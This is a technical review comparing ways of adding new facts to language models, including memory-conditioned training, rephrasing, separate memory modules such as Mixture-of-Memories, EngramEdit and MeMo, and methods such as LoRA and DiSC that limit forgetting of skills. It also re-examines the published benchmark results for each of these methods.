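Li and Goyal acknowledge that retrieval has an unfair advantage here. One of the answer options is the new fact, so the query contains words taken directly from the articles. A person asking how to update a Volvo would not include the answer in the search. The retrieval figures are therefore an upper limit for the trained models. The best trained models score 32 points (Llama) and 22 points (Mistral) below that limit in the first test, and 37 and 34 points below it in the second.

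Even with retrieved passages, Llama chose the old fact 15.9% of the time and Mistral 20.8%. Some of these answers may be due to failed searches, and others to the missing date. About 80% may be the highest score any method can reach on the second test as it stands.

### How much of the gain depends on the recall step

Without the recall step, MCT loses most of its advantage. It still beats plain CPT in every comparison, by 10 and 11 points against the distractors, but only by 2 and 4 points when the old fact is an option. It falls behind rephrasing in three of the four comparisons, including by 20 points on Mistral when the old fact is an option. On this evidence, a developer whose application has to answer without writing anything first has little reason to choose MCT over rephrasing.

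The recall step raised MCT's scores by 26 to 43 points, depending on the model and the test. Plain CPT's results ranged from no gain to a gain of 22 points. Li and Goyal were surprised that the step helped so much, because earlier research had found that writing out intermediate steps mainly helps with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. They suggest that a model is better at handling conflicting claims in its prompt than in its weights, and that the recall step moves the relevant knowledge into the prompt.

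The recall step also helped the untrained models against the distractors, so some of its benefit does not come from remembering the articles. But it made almost no difference to them when the old fact was an option, with a gain of 2 points for Llama and a slight loss for Mistral. The rise from 7.6% to 45.1% for Llama with MCT must therefore come mostly from what the model had learned. The weights are the same with and without the recall step, so they already contained information about many new facts that the model did not give in its direct answers.

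This is good evidence for half of Li and Goyal's hypothesis, that a model can store a new fact without giving it as an answer. The other half, that the model gives the old fact because the prompt resembles pretraining text, remains untested. A simple test would be to ask each question twice, once after a few lines in the style of a news report and once after a few lines from an encyclopedia, and compare the answers.

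MCT may also succeed simply because its training sequences have the same form as the test with the recall step. Each training sequence consists of some text about an entity followed by news about that entity. In the test, the model recalls some text about the entity and then gives an answer that reflects the news. Li and Goyal think this similarity is why MCT benefits most from recall. If the form matters most, the model's own memories may be unnecessary, and a passage copied from Wikipedia might work just as well. Li and Goyal don't report the two training runs that could settle this, one with real Wikipedia passages before the articles and one with chunks about unrelated entities.

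### Questions about the details

On the free-form questions, whose prompts include the new fact, Li and Goyal compared MCT only with rephrasing. They used the recall step for both methods. About 1,100 of the questions cover the causes and effects of a change, and about 3,100 cover its details, such as names and dates.

| Training | Causes and effects, Llama | Causes and effects, Mistral | Event details, Llama | Event details, Mistral |
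|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 56.8 | 61.1 | 34.9 | 47.0 |
| MCT | 65.9 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 64.3 |

MCT leads in all four columns, by 8 to 9 points on causes and effects and by more than 17 points on details. All the models did better on causes and effects than on details. Li and Goyal take this to mean that training teaches the outline of a story better than its particulars. But causes are also easier to guess, and the published comparison has no scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much guessing contributes.

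The results on event details are more convincing because a model can rarely guess a name or a date. These questions are also not multiple choice, so the results can't be explained by MCT only teaching models to favor whichever option describes a dramatic change.

The result doesn't fit the original explanation for MCT very well, though. The prompt already contains the new fact, so the old one shouldn't interfere, yet MCT still has a clear advantage. Perhaps the chunks help the model learn the articles themselves. With background about the Volvo already in its context, the model can predict the familiar parts of an article by copying, so more of the remaining loss comes from the new parts. Nobody has tested this idea, but if it is right, MCT should also help with documents that add facts without contradicting any.

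### What the models wrote when recalling

Li and Goyal read 100 of the recalled texts, all from multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. A quarter of the texts only copied or reworded the options. The rest added an average of 1.68 concrete details from memory, and the articles supported 58% of those details.

One of the texts describes an invented scandal about a rugby coach. The model correctly recalled that the coach had been in contact with players during a match, but it named Scotland as the opponent instead of South Korea and put the tournament in 2025 instead of 2026. It still chose the right multiple-choice option. Multiple-choice scores do not reflect such errors, which would matter to a user who could read the recalled text.

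Li and Goyal found no invented details in 35% of the examples. It isn't clear whether this figure includes the texts that only copied the options. If it does, only about 10 of the 75 texts with recalled details had no invented details. If it doesn't, the number is 35.

The check leaves out wrong answers, so it can't show that accurate recall leads to right ones. If the texts recalled before wrong answers were just as accurate, the benefit of recall would have to come from something else. Another useful test would be to swap the recalled texts between questions, or correct the invented details, and see whether the answers change.

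The multiple-choice format also makes recall easier, because the model sees all four options before it answers. The free-form questions state the new fact. So none of these tests requires a model to produce the new fact from the entity's name alone. A developer should add a question that does, such as "How do owners of the XC40 Recharge get software updates in 2027?"

### Whether the three methods had equal training

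A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of training, and Li and Goyal came close to this for plain CPT and MCT. Both runs make one pass over the same articles and compute the loss on the same tokens. MCT needs somewhat more computation because the network also processes the chunks. Li and Goyal don't give the chunk length, but if each chunk were 200 tokens, the 52,600 articles would need about 10.5 million extra tokens, or 19% more than plain CPT. Giving plain CPT an extra fifth of a pass over the articles would be unlikely to close gaps of 19 to 37 points.

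The comparison with rephrasing is harder to judge, since Li and Goyal don't state how many versions GPT-4o wrote or how many tokens the versions contained. One version of each invented article, at the same length, would add 3.3 million tokens, which is only 6% of the corpus but would double the text about the tested updates. Rephrasing therefore probably gave the models more practice with the relevant news than MCT did, which makes MCT's lead more impressive.

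On the other hand, the rephrasing run may have been too small to show what the method can do. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of different representations of a fact to learn it. Following this paper, Li and Goyal used a strong model to write the new versions, but they started from only five articles per update. Rephrasing has done best in experiments with far more versions than they probably had. A stronger test would increase the number of versions until the score stopped rising, then compare that score with MCT's.

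For MCT, the model writes one article per entity, or 1,000 short texts for the whole Playground, and no second model is necessary. Rephrasing needs new versions of every document, which someone then has to check for errors. MCT avoids training on such errors because the only text it generates is excluded from the loss. But to get the full benefit of MCT, the developer has to run the recall step for every question.

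### Reading the published percentages

The paper's abstract gives MCT's improvement as "up to 25.4%". This is the difference in percentage points between MCT's score of 45.1 and rephrasing's score of 19.7 on Llama in the old-fact test with the recall step. The relative increase is 129%.

Two passages in the body of the paper are easier to misread. One says MCT improves Llama's performance "from 25.4% to 39.4%" in the old-fact test. These numbers are the smallest and largest of several gains, not scores before and after training. The larger gain compares MCT with the recall step (45.1) to plain CPT without it (5.7). The other passage says MCT leads by 12.1% to 53.6% in the distractor test, and the upper figure again compares MCT with the recall step to a method without it. If every method gets the recall step, the range is 12.1 to 36.5 points.

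Li and Goyal published the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. The published abstract repeats the 25.4% figure and the finding that the best models scored below 2% on the indirect questions. It says the experiments cover "two LLM families", while the preprint says "two strong LLMs". The new wording makes the test sound broader than it was, since it included only one model from each family. The best method in the old-fact test differed between the two models, so results from a larger Llama or a second Mistral model would be valuable.

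### Later tests on the same collection

There appears to be no published replication of MCT. The closest work is by Padmanabhan and colleagues, who trained four post-trained models on the Playground's 5,000 invented articles and tested them with 500 of its multiple-choice questions. Their comparison includes plain training and a form of rephrasing in which each model rewrites the articles itself, but it doesn't include MCT, although Goyal is an author of both this paper and the earlier one on MCT.

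| Model | Before training | Plain training | Self-written rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.4 | 44.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 35.4 | 32.2 |

Rephrasing helped two of the models slightly and made the other two worse. With 500 questions, a gap of up to about 6 points could be due to chance, and only the smallest model's loss exceeds that, by a small margin. These results agree with Llama's in the earlier paper, where rephrasing and plain CPT tied on the distractor test with the recall step. They don't match the large gains that rephrasing brought for Mistral, although those came from versions that GPT-4o wrote in several styles.

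Padmanabhan and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before giving a letter, and took a majority vote over five answers to each question. Writing out the reasoning works much like a recall step, and post-trained models can do it without worked examples. The researchers did not report scores for direct answers, so we can't tell from their results whether recall matters as much for post-trained models as it did for the two base models.

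Their own method, a form of context distillation, reached 49.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well above plain training. It shows the model a sentence from an article without the preceding sentences, and trains it to match the predictions that a frozen copy makes for that sentence after reading them. MCT's 60.7% on Llama does not show that MCT is better, because the two papers used different versions of Llama, training text and question sets. Settling this would take a direct comparison that includes post-trained models, since most developers work with these and nobody has reported trying MCT on one.

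Until someone runs that comparison, the choice between MCT and rephrasing depends mainly on how the model will be used. MCT is worth trying for a model that writes some reasoning before it answers, especially when users will ask about details and the documents concern well-known entities. Rephrasing is the safer choice for a model that answers directly. A developer could also combine the two by placing memory chunks before the rephrased articles, which would vary both the memories and the article text. Li and Goyal did not try this, but it needs no new tools, and a test on a few hundred articles would take little compute.

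## Keeping new facts in a separate memory

Researchers also use "memory-based" for methods that put the new facts in an added store or module and, unlike MCT, leave the model's original weights fixed. Most of these methods differ from retrieval because they add no text to the prompt. The memory instead acts inside the network or on its output probabilities.

Keeping the model's weights fixed makes an update easy to undo. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) adds 11 small networks to a frozen Qwen3-4B model, and removing them restores the original exactly. However, a stored fact can change the answer to an unrelated question, because answers come from the model and the memory together. This can happen even though training never overwrites anything, which is why many researchers expect fixed weights to prevent forgetting.

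### Compression Memory Training

*CMT* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Compression Memory Training, which turns each document into 24 vectors that a model can process as if they were words. The developer first uses practice documents with questions and answers to train a compressor, built from Llama-2-7B, and some smaller networks that read the memory. The model that answers the questions stays frozen. The loss counts only the answers, so the compressor learns to keep what helps answer questions.

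After this preparation, new documents need no further training:

1. The compressor reads each new document once and saves its 24 vectors in a memory bank.
2. When a question arrives, the compressor turns it into vectors too, and the software selects the documents with the most similar vectors.
3. A cross-attention network merges the selected documents into a single set of 24 vectors, giving more weight to those that match the question.
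4. Another network converts this set into keys and values, the form in which a transformer keeps text it has already read. The frozen model then answers the question.

The vectors save computation but not disk space. Each Llama-2-7B vector has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, the vectors for one document take up about 200 kilobytes. The documents themselves have at most 1,024 tokens, which is about 5 kilobytes of plain text.

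The baseline closest to continued pretraining trains on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss and then fine-tunes on question answering. With Llama-2-7B, its exact-match scores were 12.4% on StreamingQA (questions about news), 13.3% on SQuAD (Wikipedia) and 18.5% on ArchivalQA (old New York Times articles). Compression Memory Training scored clearly higher, at 18.4%, 19.5% and 21.7% respectively, but still failed to match the reference answer on about four questions in five. Li, Sun and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers and did not test LoRA or the model's knowledge of facts outside the documents.

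As the bank grew, the F1 score on the first 200 documents fell under every method, though more slowly with Compression Memory Training than with ordinary training. The saved vectors for these documents never changed, so the decline must come from how the system selects and merges them. Adding irrelevant text written by GPT-4o had little effect on the scores, which suggests that competition between similar documents causes the decline.

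### Mixture-of-Memories

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stores new facts as questions with short answers. The system also has two trained networks that improve the frozen model's general predictions, and a small router that sets how much weight each gets at every token. These networks don't change when the developer adds a fact.

To add a fact, the developer writes a question and its answer into the store. The software saves the answer with two descriptions of the question, one based on the frozen model's internal state and one on word counts. For each user question, it finds the stored question that matches best. A gate then estimates the probability that the stored answer is right, using the strength of the match, its lead over the runner-up and three other signals. The final prediction is

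$$P(w_t) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{core}}(w_t) + \alpha\,P_{\text{store}}(w_t)$$

where $P_{\text{core}}$ comes from the frozen model and the two networks, and $P_{\text{store}}$ gives all its probability to the next token of the stored answer. If the gate rejects the match, $\alpha$ is 0 and the store has no effect. If it accepts, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the stored token always wins and the system copies the answer word for word.

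Lu and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they took 200 facts that it had got wrong and wrote them into an empty store. They also retested it on 200 other questions that it had answered correctly. Exact match on the written facts rose from 0.5% to 99.5% for Mistral and 100% for Llama. Only one of the 400 answers to the other questions became wrong. Llama had correctly said that the film *Call Me by Your Name* came out in 2017, but with the store it answered "May 11, 2018".

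The test of new facts repeated the exact questions in the store, so the near-perfect scores show only that the system can find an entry again. The single error in 400 is more informative, because it is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.4% even with a small store. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger store makes wrong matches more likely.

They did not run CPT or LoRA on this test, but they compared all the methods on five public question sets. The table gives the F1 score on Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, and the average over all five sets.

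| Method | Mistral, Natural Questions | Mistral, average | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.6 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 33.2 |
| CPT | 12.2 | 30.5 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| LoRA | 18.2 | 32.3 | 19.4 | 29.9 |
| Retrieval | 22.6 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 26.2 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 36.8 |

Mixture-of-Memories did not score below the original model on any of the five benchmarks, while CPT and LoRA each did on several. But the comparison is uneven because the store held questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training sets, whereas the CPT run used Wikipedia text. When the researchers tested the store's contribution separately, it added 8 to 9 points on three of the benchmarks, so it may account for much of the lead.

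Preparing the system takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, mostly for the two networks rather than the store. After that, adding a fact takes almost no computation. The system increases the memory needed for the weights from 14.0 to 17.6 gigabytes and slows writing from 53 to 35 tokens per second, though retrieval was slower still, at 25. The store suits predictable, direct questions with short answers. The system could not use an entry stating that H&M has left Russia to list clothes shops in Moscow, because it can only copy the stored answer or ignore it.

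### EngramEdit

Some recent models have a built-in table of vectors for short sequences of tokens (n-grams). When one of these n-grams appears in the text, the model adds its vector to the calculation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) updates facts by adjusting these vectors, and tests the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the table.

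Suppose the new fact is that Anna Reid runs Calder Foods, and that each word is one token. In the prompt "The chief executive of Calder Foods is", the model looks up three sequences when it reaches "Foods": "Calder Foods", "of Calder Foods" and "executive of Calder Foods". EngramEdit changes their vectors in four steps:

1. The model writes four rewordings of the prompt, which bring in other sequences, such as "runs Calder Foods".
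2. Gradient descent finds a change to the looked-up information that makes the model answer "Anna Reid" in all five wordings. The weights stay fixed.
3. The software lists every sequence of two to four tokens that ends at the company's name in these wordings.
4. It divides the required change among their vectors.

The last step covers a whole batch of facts at once by minimizing

$$\sum_{p}\Big\|\sum_{j} A_{pj}u_j - b_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

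Here $u_j$ is the change to the vector for sequence $j$, and $b_p$ is the total change that wording $p$ needs. $A_{pj}$ is 1 if wording $p$ contains sequence $j$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common sequences, because these also appear in unrelated text. The software saves the changes separately and leaves the original table intact.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits, one after another, from each of two datasets. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and its control prompts cover the same kind of fact about other people. ZsRE contains real questions and answers, with unrelated questions as controls. The table compares EngramEdit with ordinary fine-tuning and AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives more capacity to the more important parts of the correction.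 CounterFact scores measure how often the model ranks the correct one of two answers higher, and ZsRE scores measure how many tokens of the answer it predicts correctly.

| Method | CounterFact: edited prompt | New wording | Controls | ZsRE: edited question | New wording | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
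| AdaLoRA | 61.1 | 27.5 | 51.1 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 46.8 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

EngramEdit learned the new facts best in both collections. The two baselines trained only a single layer, and only on short prompts, so their results are weak evidence of what CPT on varied documents could achieve. The rewordings mattered a lot. Without them, EngramEdit scored 75.0% on new wordings of the CounterFact facts.

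After 5,000 edits to CounterFact facts, the method failed on only 49 edited prompts, and 48 of those involved the 433 facts that shared a token sequence with another edited fact. The model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability, with the largest drop on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Cai and colleagues used MQuAKE, a set of questions that each depend on several facts, to test whether the model could combine its updates. In one case, the updates make the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state. The model is then asked who is head of state in Santos's country of citizenship. The question doesn't mention the United Kingdom, so the second update can't take effect until the model writes that name. When models answered directly, EngramEdit scored 9.5% on two-step questions, close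 to fine-tuning's 7.9%. When they reasoned step by step, it scored 36.9%, against 12.6% for fine-tuning and 1.2% for AdaLoRA. On four-step questions, the three methods scored 15.1%, 9.7% and 2.3%. As with MCT, the model gets the full benefit of the update only if it writes something down first.

EngramEdit takes up to 25 steps of gradient descent per fact, and 5,000 edits changed 22,778 vectors, which would fill about 140 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A stricter limitation is that it only works on models with an n-gram table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have similar tables, but nobody has published results for EngramEdit on either model. EngramEdit also needs each fact written as a subject, a relation and a new answer, so it is hard to use with news articles, as are other knowledge-editing methods.

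### MeMo, a second model as the memory

*MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the new knowledge in a separate, smaller language model. A generator model turns the documents into questions and answers, including questions that connect several documents, and the smaller model trains on these. At test time, the main model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, sends them to the smaller model, and combines the replies into an answer. This works even if the main model's weights are secret, because the two models exchange only text.

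With Qwen2.5-32B as the main model and a 14-billion-parameter memory, MeMo answered 48.3% of the questions on MuSiQue, a test that combines facts from several Wikipedia passages. The best retrieval system scored 42.2%. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, the scores were 26.9% and 21.4%. Preparing the memory for just ten NarrativeQA documents took about 200 GPU-hours to write 1.28 million question-answer pairs and 150 more to train on them. Quek and colleagues did not test CPT because it might weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. They also did not test whether consulting the memory makes the main model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly.

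MeMo protects the main model's weights, but updates can still damage the memory model. To add a second set of documents, the researchers trained another memory model on it and merged the weights of the two memory models. With Qwen as the main model, the merged memory scored 11 points lower than one retrained on all the documents. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 19 points lower. Avoiding that loss means retraining the memory on all the documents each time new ones are added.

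### Whether fixed weights prevent forgetting

EngramEdit provides the clearest evidence that leaving a model's weights alone does not prevent forgetting. On the ZsRE control questions, 5.3% of the model's predictions went from right to wrong after 2,000 edits, compared with 2.3% for AdaLoRA, which changes the weights. About 41.5% of the predictions were right at the start, so EngramEdit lost roughly 13% of those correct predictions and AdaLoRA 5%. However, AdaLoRA also learned much less, which makes it easier to avoid damage.

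The results are reversed on CounterFact, where AdaLoRA does far more damage. Its control prompts are about the same kind of fact as the edits, such as another person's native language. Perhaps changes to the weights tend to spread to similar facts, while changes to n-gram vectors spread to text that happens to share the same words.

Cai and colleagues examined the errors on CounterFact's control prompts. The model answered 17,534 of these prompts correctly before editing and got 567 of them wrong afterwards. Of those 567, 92% had triggered at least one changed vector. Among prompts that triggered none, the model got only 0.28% wrong. It follows that about 1,800 prompts triggered a changed vector and that the model got nearly 30% of them wrong. The overall damage was small mainly because unrelated prompts seldom triggered a changed vector.

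The control prompts also leave out the riskiest case, a different question about the same subject. In the Calder Foods example, the changed vector for "Calder Foods" affects every question that names the company, including one about where it bakes its bread. EngramEdit includes a KL penalty that limits changes to how the model continues "Calder Foods is a", but neither collection tests whether this protects the company's other facts.

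Other designs depend just as heavily on reading the memory at the right time. *MEMOIR* (2025) stores edits in an added module and does not normally use it for unrelated prompts. Without the gate that decides whether to use the module, the score on those prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.7. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that the gate in one such system fired wrongly about 18% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.97 did not help, because wrong matches scored even higher. The top match's lead over the runner-up was a better signal, which is a point in favor of the gate in Mixture-of-Memories.

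Singh also showed that common benchmarks can't reveal this problem. All 1,689 questions taken from three of them were about edited facts, so none required a system to ignore its memory. A system that always used its memory would therefore look perfect. Removing the relevant entry for half the questions made it possible to test whether the gate ignored the memory when it should.

Updating only part of a memory can reduce forgetting considerably. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots, whose contents were learned during pretraining. They taught it 1,000 facts by training only the slots that the model used heavily for a new fact but rarely for ordinary text. The F1 score on Natural Questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning when the methods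 had learned the new facts equally well. Training every slot used for a fact caused more forgetting, even though the rest of the model stayed frozen.

A developer who chooses a separate memory should therefore test it at its full planned size, with questions about facts not in it. Many of these questions should concern the same entities as the stored facts, because wrong matches are most likely there. The developer should also compare the results with ordinary search. Singh tested editors on RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether related facts change while other facts about the subject stay the same. Putting the new fact in the prompt beat every editor tested, including those with separate memories. It scored 0.40 and 0.44 on two models, while the best editor on each scored 0.34 and 0.29.

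## Limiting damage to existing knowledge and skills

An update that changes a model's weights can make the model forget old facts that are still true, or lose a skill such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or writing code. One can happen without the other. When *InstructReplay* fine-tuned three models on new facts, their scores for following instructions fell by 45 points on average, while their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely changed.

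### What plain training does to skills

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested four post-trained models before and after training them on the Playground's invented articles. They measured mathematics with a set of hard problems, coding with HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and instruction following with IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as those on length and format. Plain training raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the Playground's questions from 15.5% to 40.9%, but lowered its scores in mathematics from 49.9% to 24.5%, coding from 78.7% to 69.5% and instruction following from 80.7% to 65.8%. Scores on four other tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, each changed by less than 5 points.

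They then tried four common safeguards. One was self-written rephrasing, since a model already finds its own wording probable and may need to change less to learn from it. The others were a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, LoRA at rank 16, and token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which makes surprising tokens count for less. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight of a token with loss $\ell_t$ as

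$$w_t = \max\left(e^{-\ell_t/\tau},\ 0.01\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the median of the average losses of the texts in the batch. If $\tau$ is 2, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.71, and a token with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.10.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the change in the Playground score. The second is the average change in instruction following, mathematics and coding. Both are in percentage points.

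| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +25.4 / −16.5 | +15.0 / −10.6 | +18.2 / −12.2 | +19.1 / −9.2 |
| Self-written rephrasing | +27.4 / −15.2 | +17.3 / −13.8 | +11.7 / −9.5 | +15.9 / −19.5 |
| KL penalty | +24.6 / −12.3 | +13.6 / −11.4 | +10.9 / −1.8 | +14.5 / −7.1 |
| Token reweighting | +21.4 / −13.8 | +12.3 / −8.4 | +15.5 / −0.4 | +12.7 / −8.9 |
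| LoRA | +20.1 / −3.7 | +10.9 / −3.0 | +18.6 / −2.2 | +13.6 / +2.0 |

No safeguard both protected skills and preserved learning on all four models. Rephrasing did the most harm, cutting Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score from 85.5% to 49.9%. The KL penalty and token reweighting protected the smallest model well but did little for the others. Token reweighting also reduced learning on every model, which is not surprising because it gives less weight to words the model didn't expect, and these are usually the words that state a new fact.

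LoRA protected skills best, but on three models it learned 4 to 6 points less than plain training. It matched plain training on Qwen-2.5-3B, but on BioASQ, the researchers' other collection of 3,226 biomedical documents, LoRA lowered the same model's score on questions about the documents from 67.8% to 62.5%.

All these runs used the learning rate at which plain training scored highest on the new facts. That rate may not suit any of the safeguards, and it favors learning new facts over protecting existing knowledge and skills.

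### Why skills from post-training go first

Instruction following, mathematics and coding are also the skills that improved most in post-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues showed this by testing the base version of each model. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Test | Base model | Post-trained model | After plain training on the Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
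| Mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |

For each model, the paper compared how much each test score rose during post-training with how much it fell during the update. The correlation was 0.83 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The paper concludes that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state.

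The correlations somewhat overstate the evidence for this explanation. Each rests on seven tests, and the post-trained score enters both quantities, so an unusually high score on one test would inflate both the gain from post-training and the loss after the update. The results for Qwen3-8B are also mixed. Post-training had lowered its BBH score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and the update raised it to 53.9%, as the explanation predicts. But post-training had also lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 47.4% to 34.7%, and the update lowered it further, to 26.9%. Still, the three skills declined on all four models, so they are the first things to test after an update.

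Some of this loss may be a change in answering style. *InstructReplay* fine-tuned its models on question-answer pairs whose answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models then answered everything briefly. Their typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt called for an all-lowercase letter asking a friend to go and vote. The original model wrote 155 words in lowercase, and the fine-tuned one wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter. On BBH, the share of answers from which the grading program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%. A model that skips its reasoning or ignores the answer format may still have the ability being tested, although the result for a user is much the same.

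### Lower learning rates and DiSC

The simplest protection is to lower the learning rate. Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated plain training at ten learning rates and looked for the best Playground score among runs that lost no more than about 5 points on each of the three skills. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss in mathematics shrank from 25.4 points to 4.6, while the Playground score fell only from 40.9% to 36.3%, still slightly above LoRA's 35.6%. Across the four models, staying within the limit lowered plain training's Playground score by between 1 and 6 points.

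*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found a similar pattern when it taught Qwen3-4B to write in Galician. A small learning rate reduced the average drop on four general tests from 14.3 points to 0.7. It also lowered the trained model's win rate against the original in Galician from 89.0% to 77.5%, so protecting general skills sacrificed more of the new learning than in the earlier result. Token reweighting had almost the same effect, with an average drop of 0.9 points and the same win rate.

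Padmanabhan and colleagues developed Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC) to learn more within the same limit on losses. DiSC starts with two copies of the post-trained model, a frozen teacher $M_T$ and a student $M_S$ that it trains. For each article, with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it works as follows:

1. The software picks five sentences, always including the last one.
2. The teacher reads the article from the beginning and predicts the tokens of each chosen sentence.
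3. The student predicts the same tokens, but sees only the chosen sentence.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

If $I$ is the set of chosen sentences, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiSC}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{M_T}(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \parallel P_{M_S}(s_i)\big)$$

Suppose an article reports that Calder Foods is moving production from Leeds to York, and a later sentence begins "Calder Foods will now bake its bread in". The teacher has the earlier sentences in its context, so it gives "York" a high probability. Without them, the student can match that probability only if its weights contain the fact. Where the earlier sentences make no difference to a prediction, the two copies agree at the start of training, so the student's prediction doesn't need to change. Ordinary next-token training would still push the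 model towards the exact word in the article.

The table gives Playground scores within the five-point limit. The middle column is for an older form of context distillation, in which the model must write continuations of each document before training.

| Model | Plain training | Older context distillation | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
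| Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

DiSC scored highest on all four models. Its leads over plain training of 8 points on Qwen-2.5-7B and 11 on Llama are too large to be chance in a test of 500 questions, but its leads of 4 and 5 points on the other two models could be. The researchers also applied the limit loosely. DiSC lost 6.1 points of instruction following on Llama and 5.5 points of mathematics on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the older method lost 9.6 points of instruction following on Qwen3-8B. Llama's higher DiSC score of 49.5% came from a run without the limit, in which it lost 10 points of instruction following. With plain training tuned for the highest Playground score, Llama lost 17 points and reached only 35.1%.

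The reason DiSC works is less clear. Padmanabhan and colleagues started from earlier research in which models forgot more when their predictions moved further from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence on the training text. Their data support this weakly for the Playground, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. Three of the four correlations for BioASQ were negative. Each correlation covers only six training runs.

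Another limitation of DiSC is that it teaches only what the earlier part of an article helps predict in a later sentence. If a fact first appears in the last sentence, the teacher's context doesn't include it either, so the student isn't trained to learn it. Journalists usually put the news near the top, which helps. For other documents, a developer could add a copy with the sentences in a different order.

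### Why replay differs from a penalty on the weights

Replay tries to limit the damage by changing the training text. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that replay changes what training converges to, whereas a penalty on changes to the weights only slows the model's progress towards the result it would reach without the penalty.

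They analyze a very simple transformer with one layer. It holds a table in which the entry $y_{o,s}$ states how strongly token $s$ supports answer $o$. To score an answer, the model adds up the entries for the tokens in the prompt, each multiplied by the attention $a_s$ that the token receives:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s a_s\, y_{o,s}$$

With enough training, the entries for a token such as "John" come to depend only on how often John appears with each answer in the training text, whatever their starting values. If the update contains only new people called John, the table ends up describing only them.

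Replay changes the frequencies themselves. If a share $\alpha$ of the training text is new, the distribution of answers that go with token $s$ becomes

$$P_s = (1-\alpha)\,P_s^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,P_s^{\text{new}}$$

Suppose half of the Johns in the old text studied mathematics and none in the new text did. With 20% replay, mathematics keeps a 10% share instead of falling to zero.

A weight penalty instead adds a term to the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ on the new text:

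$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_j c_j\,(v_j - v_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

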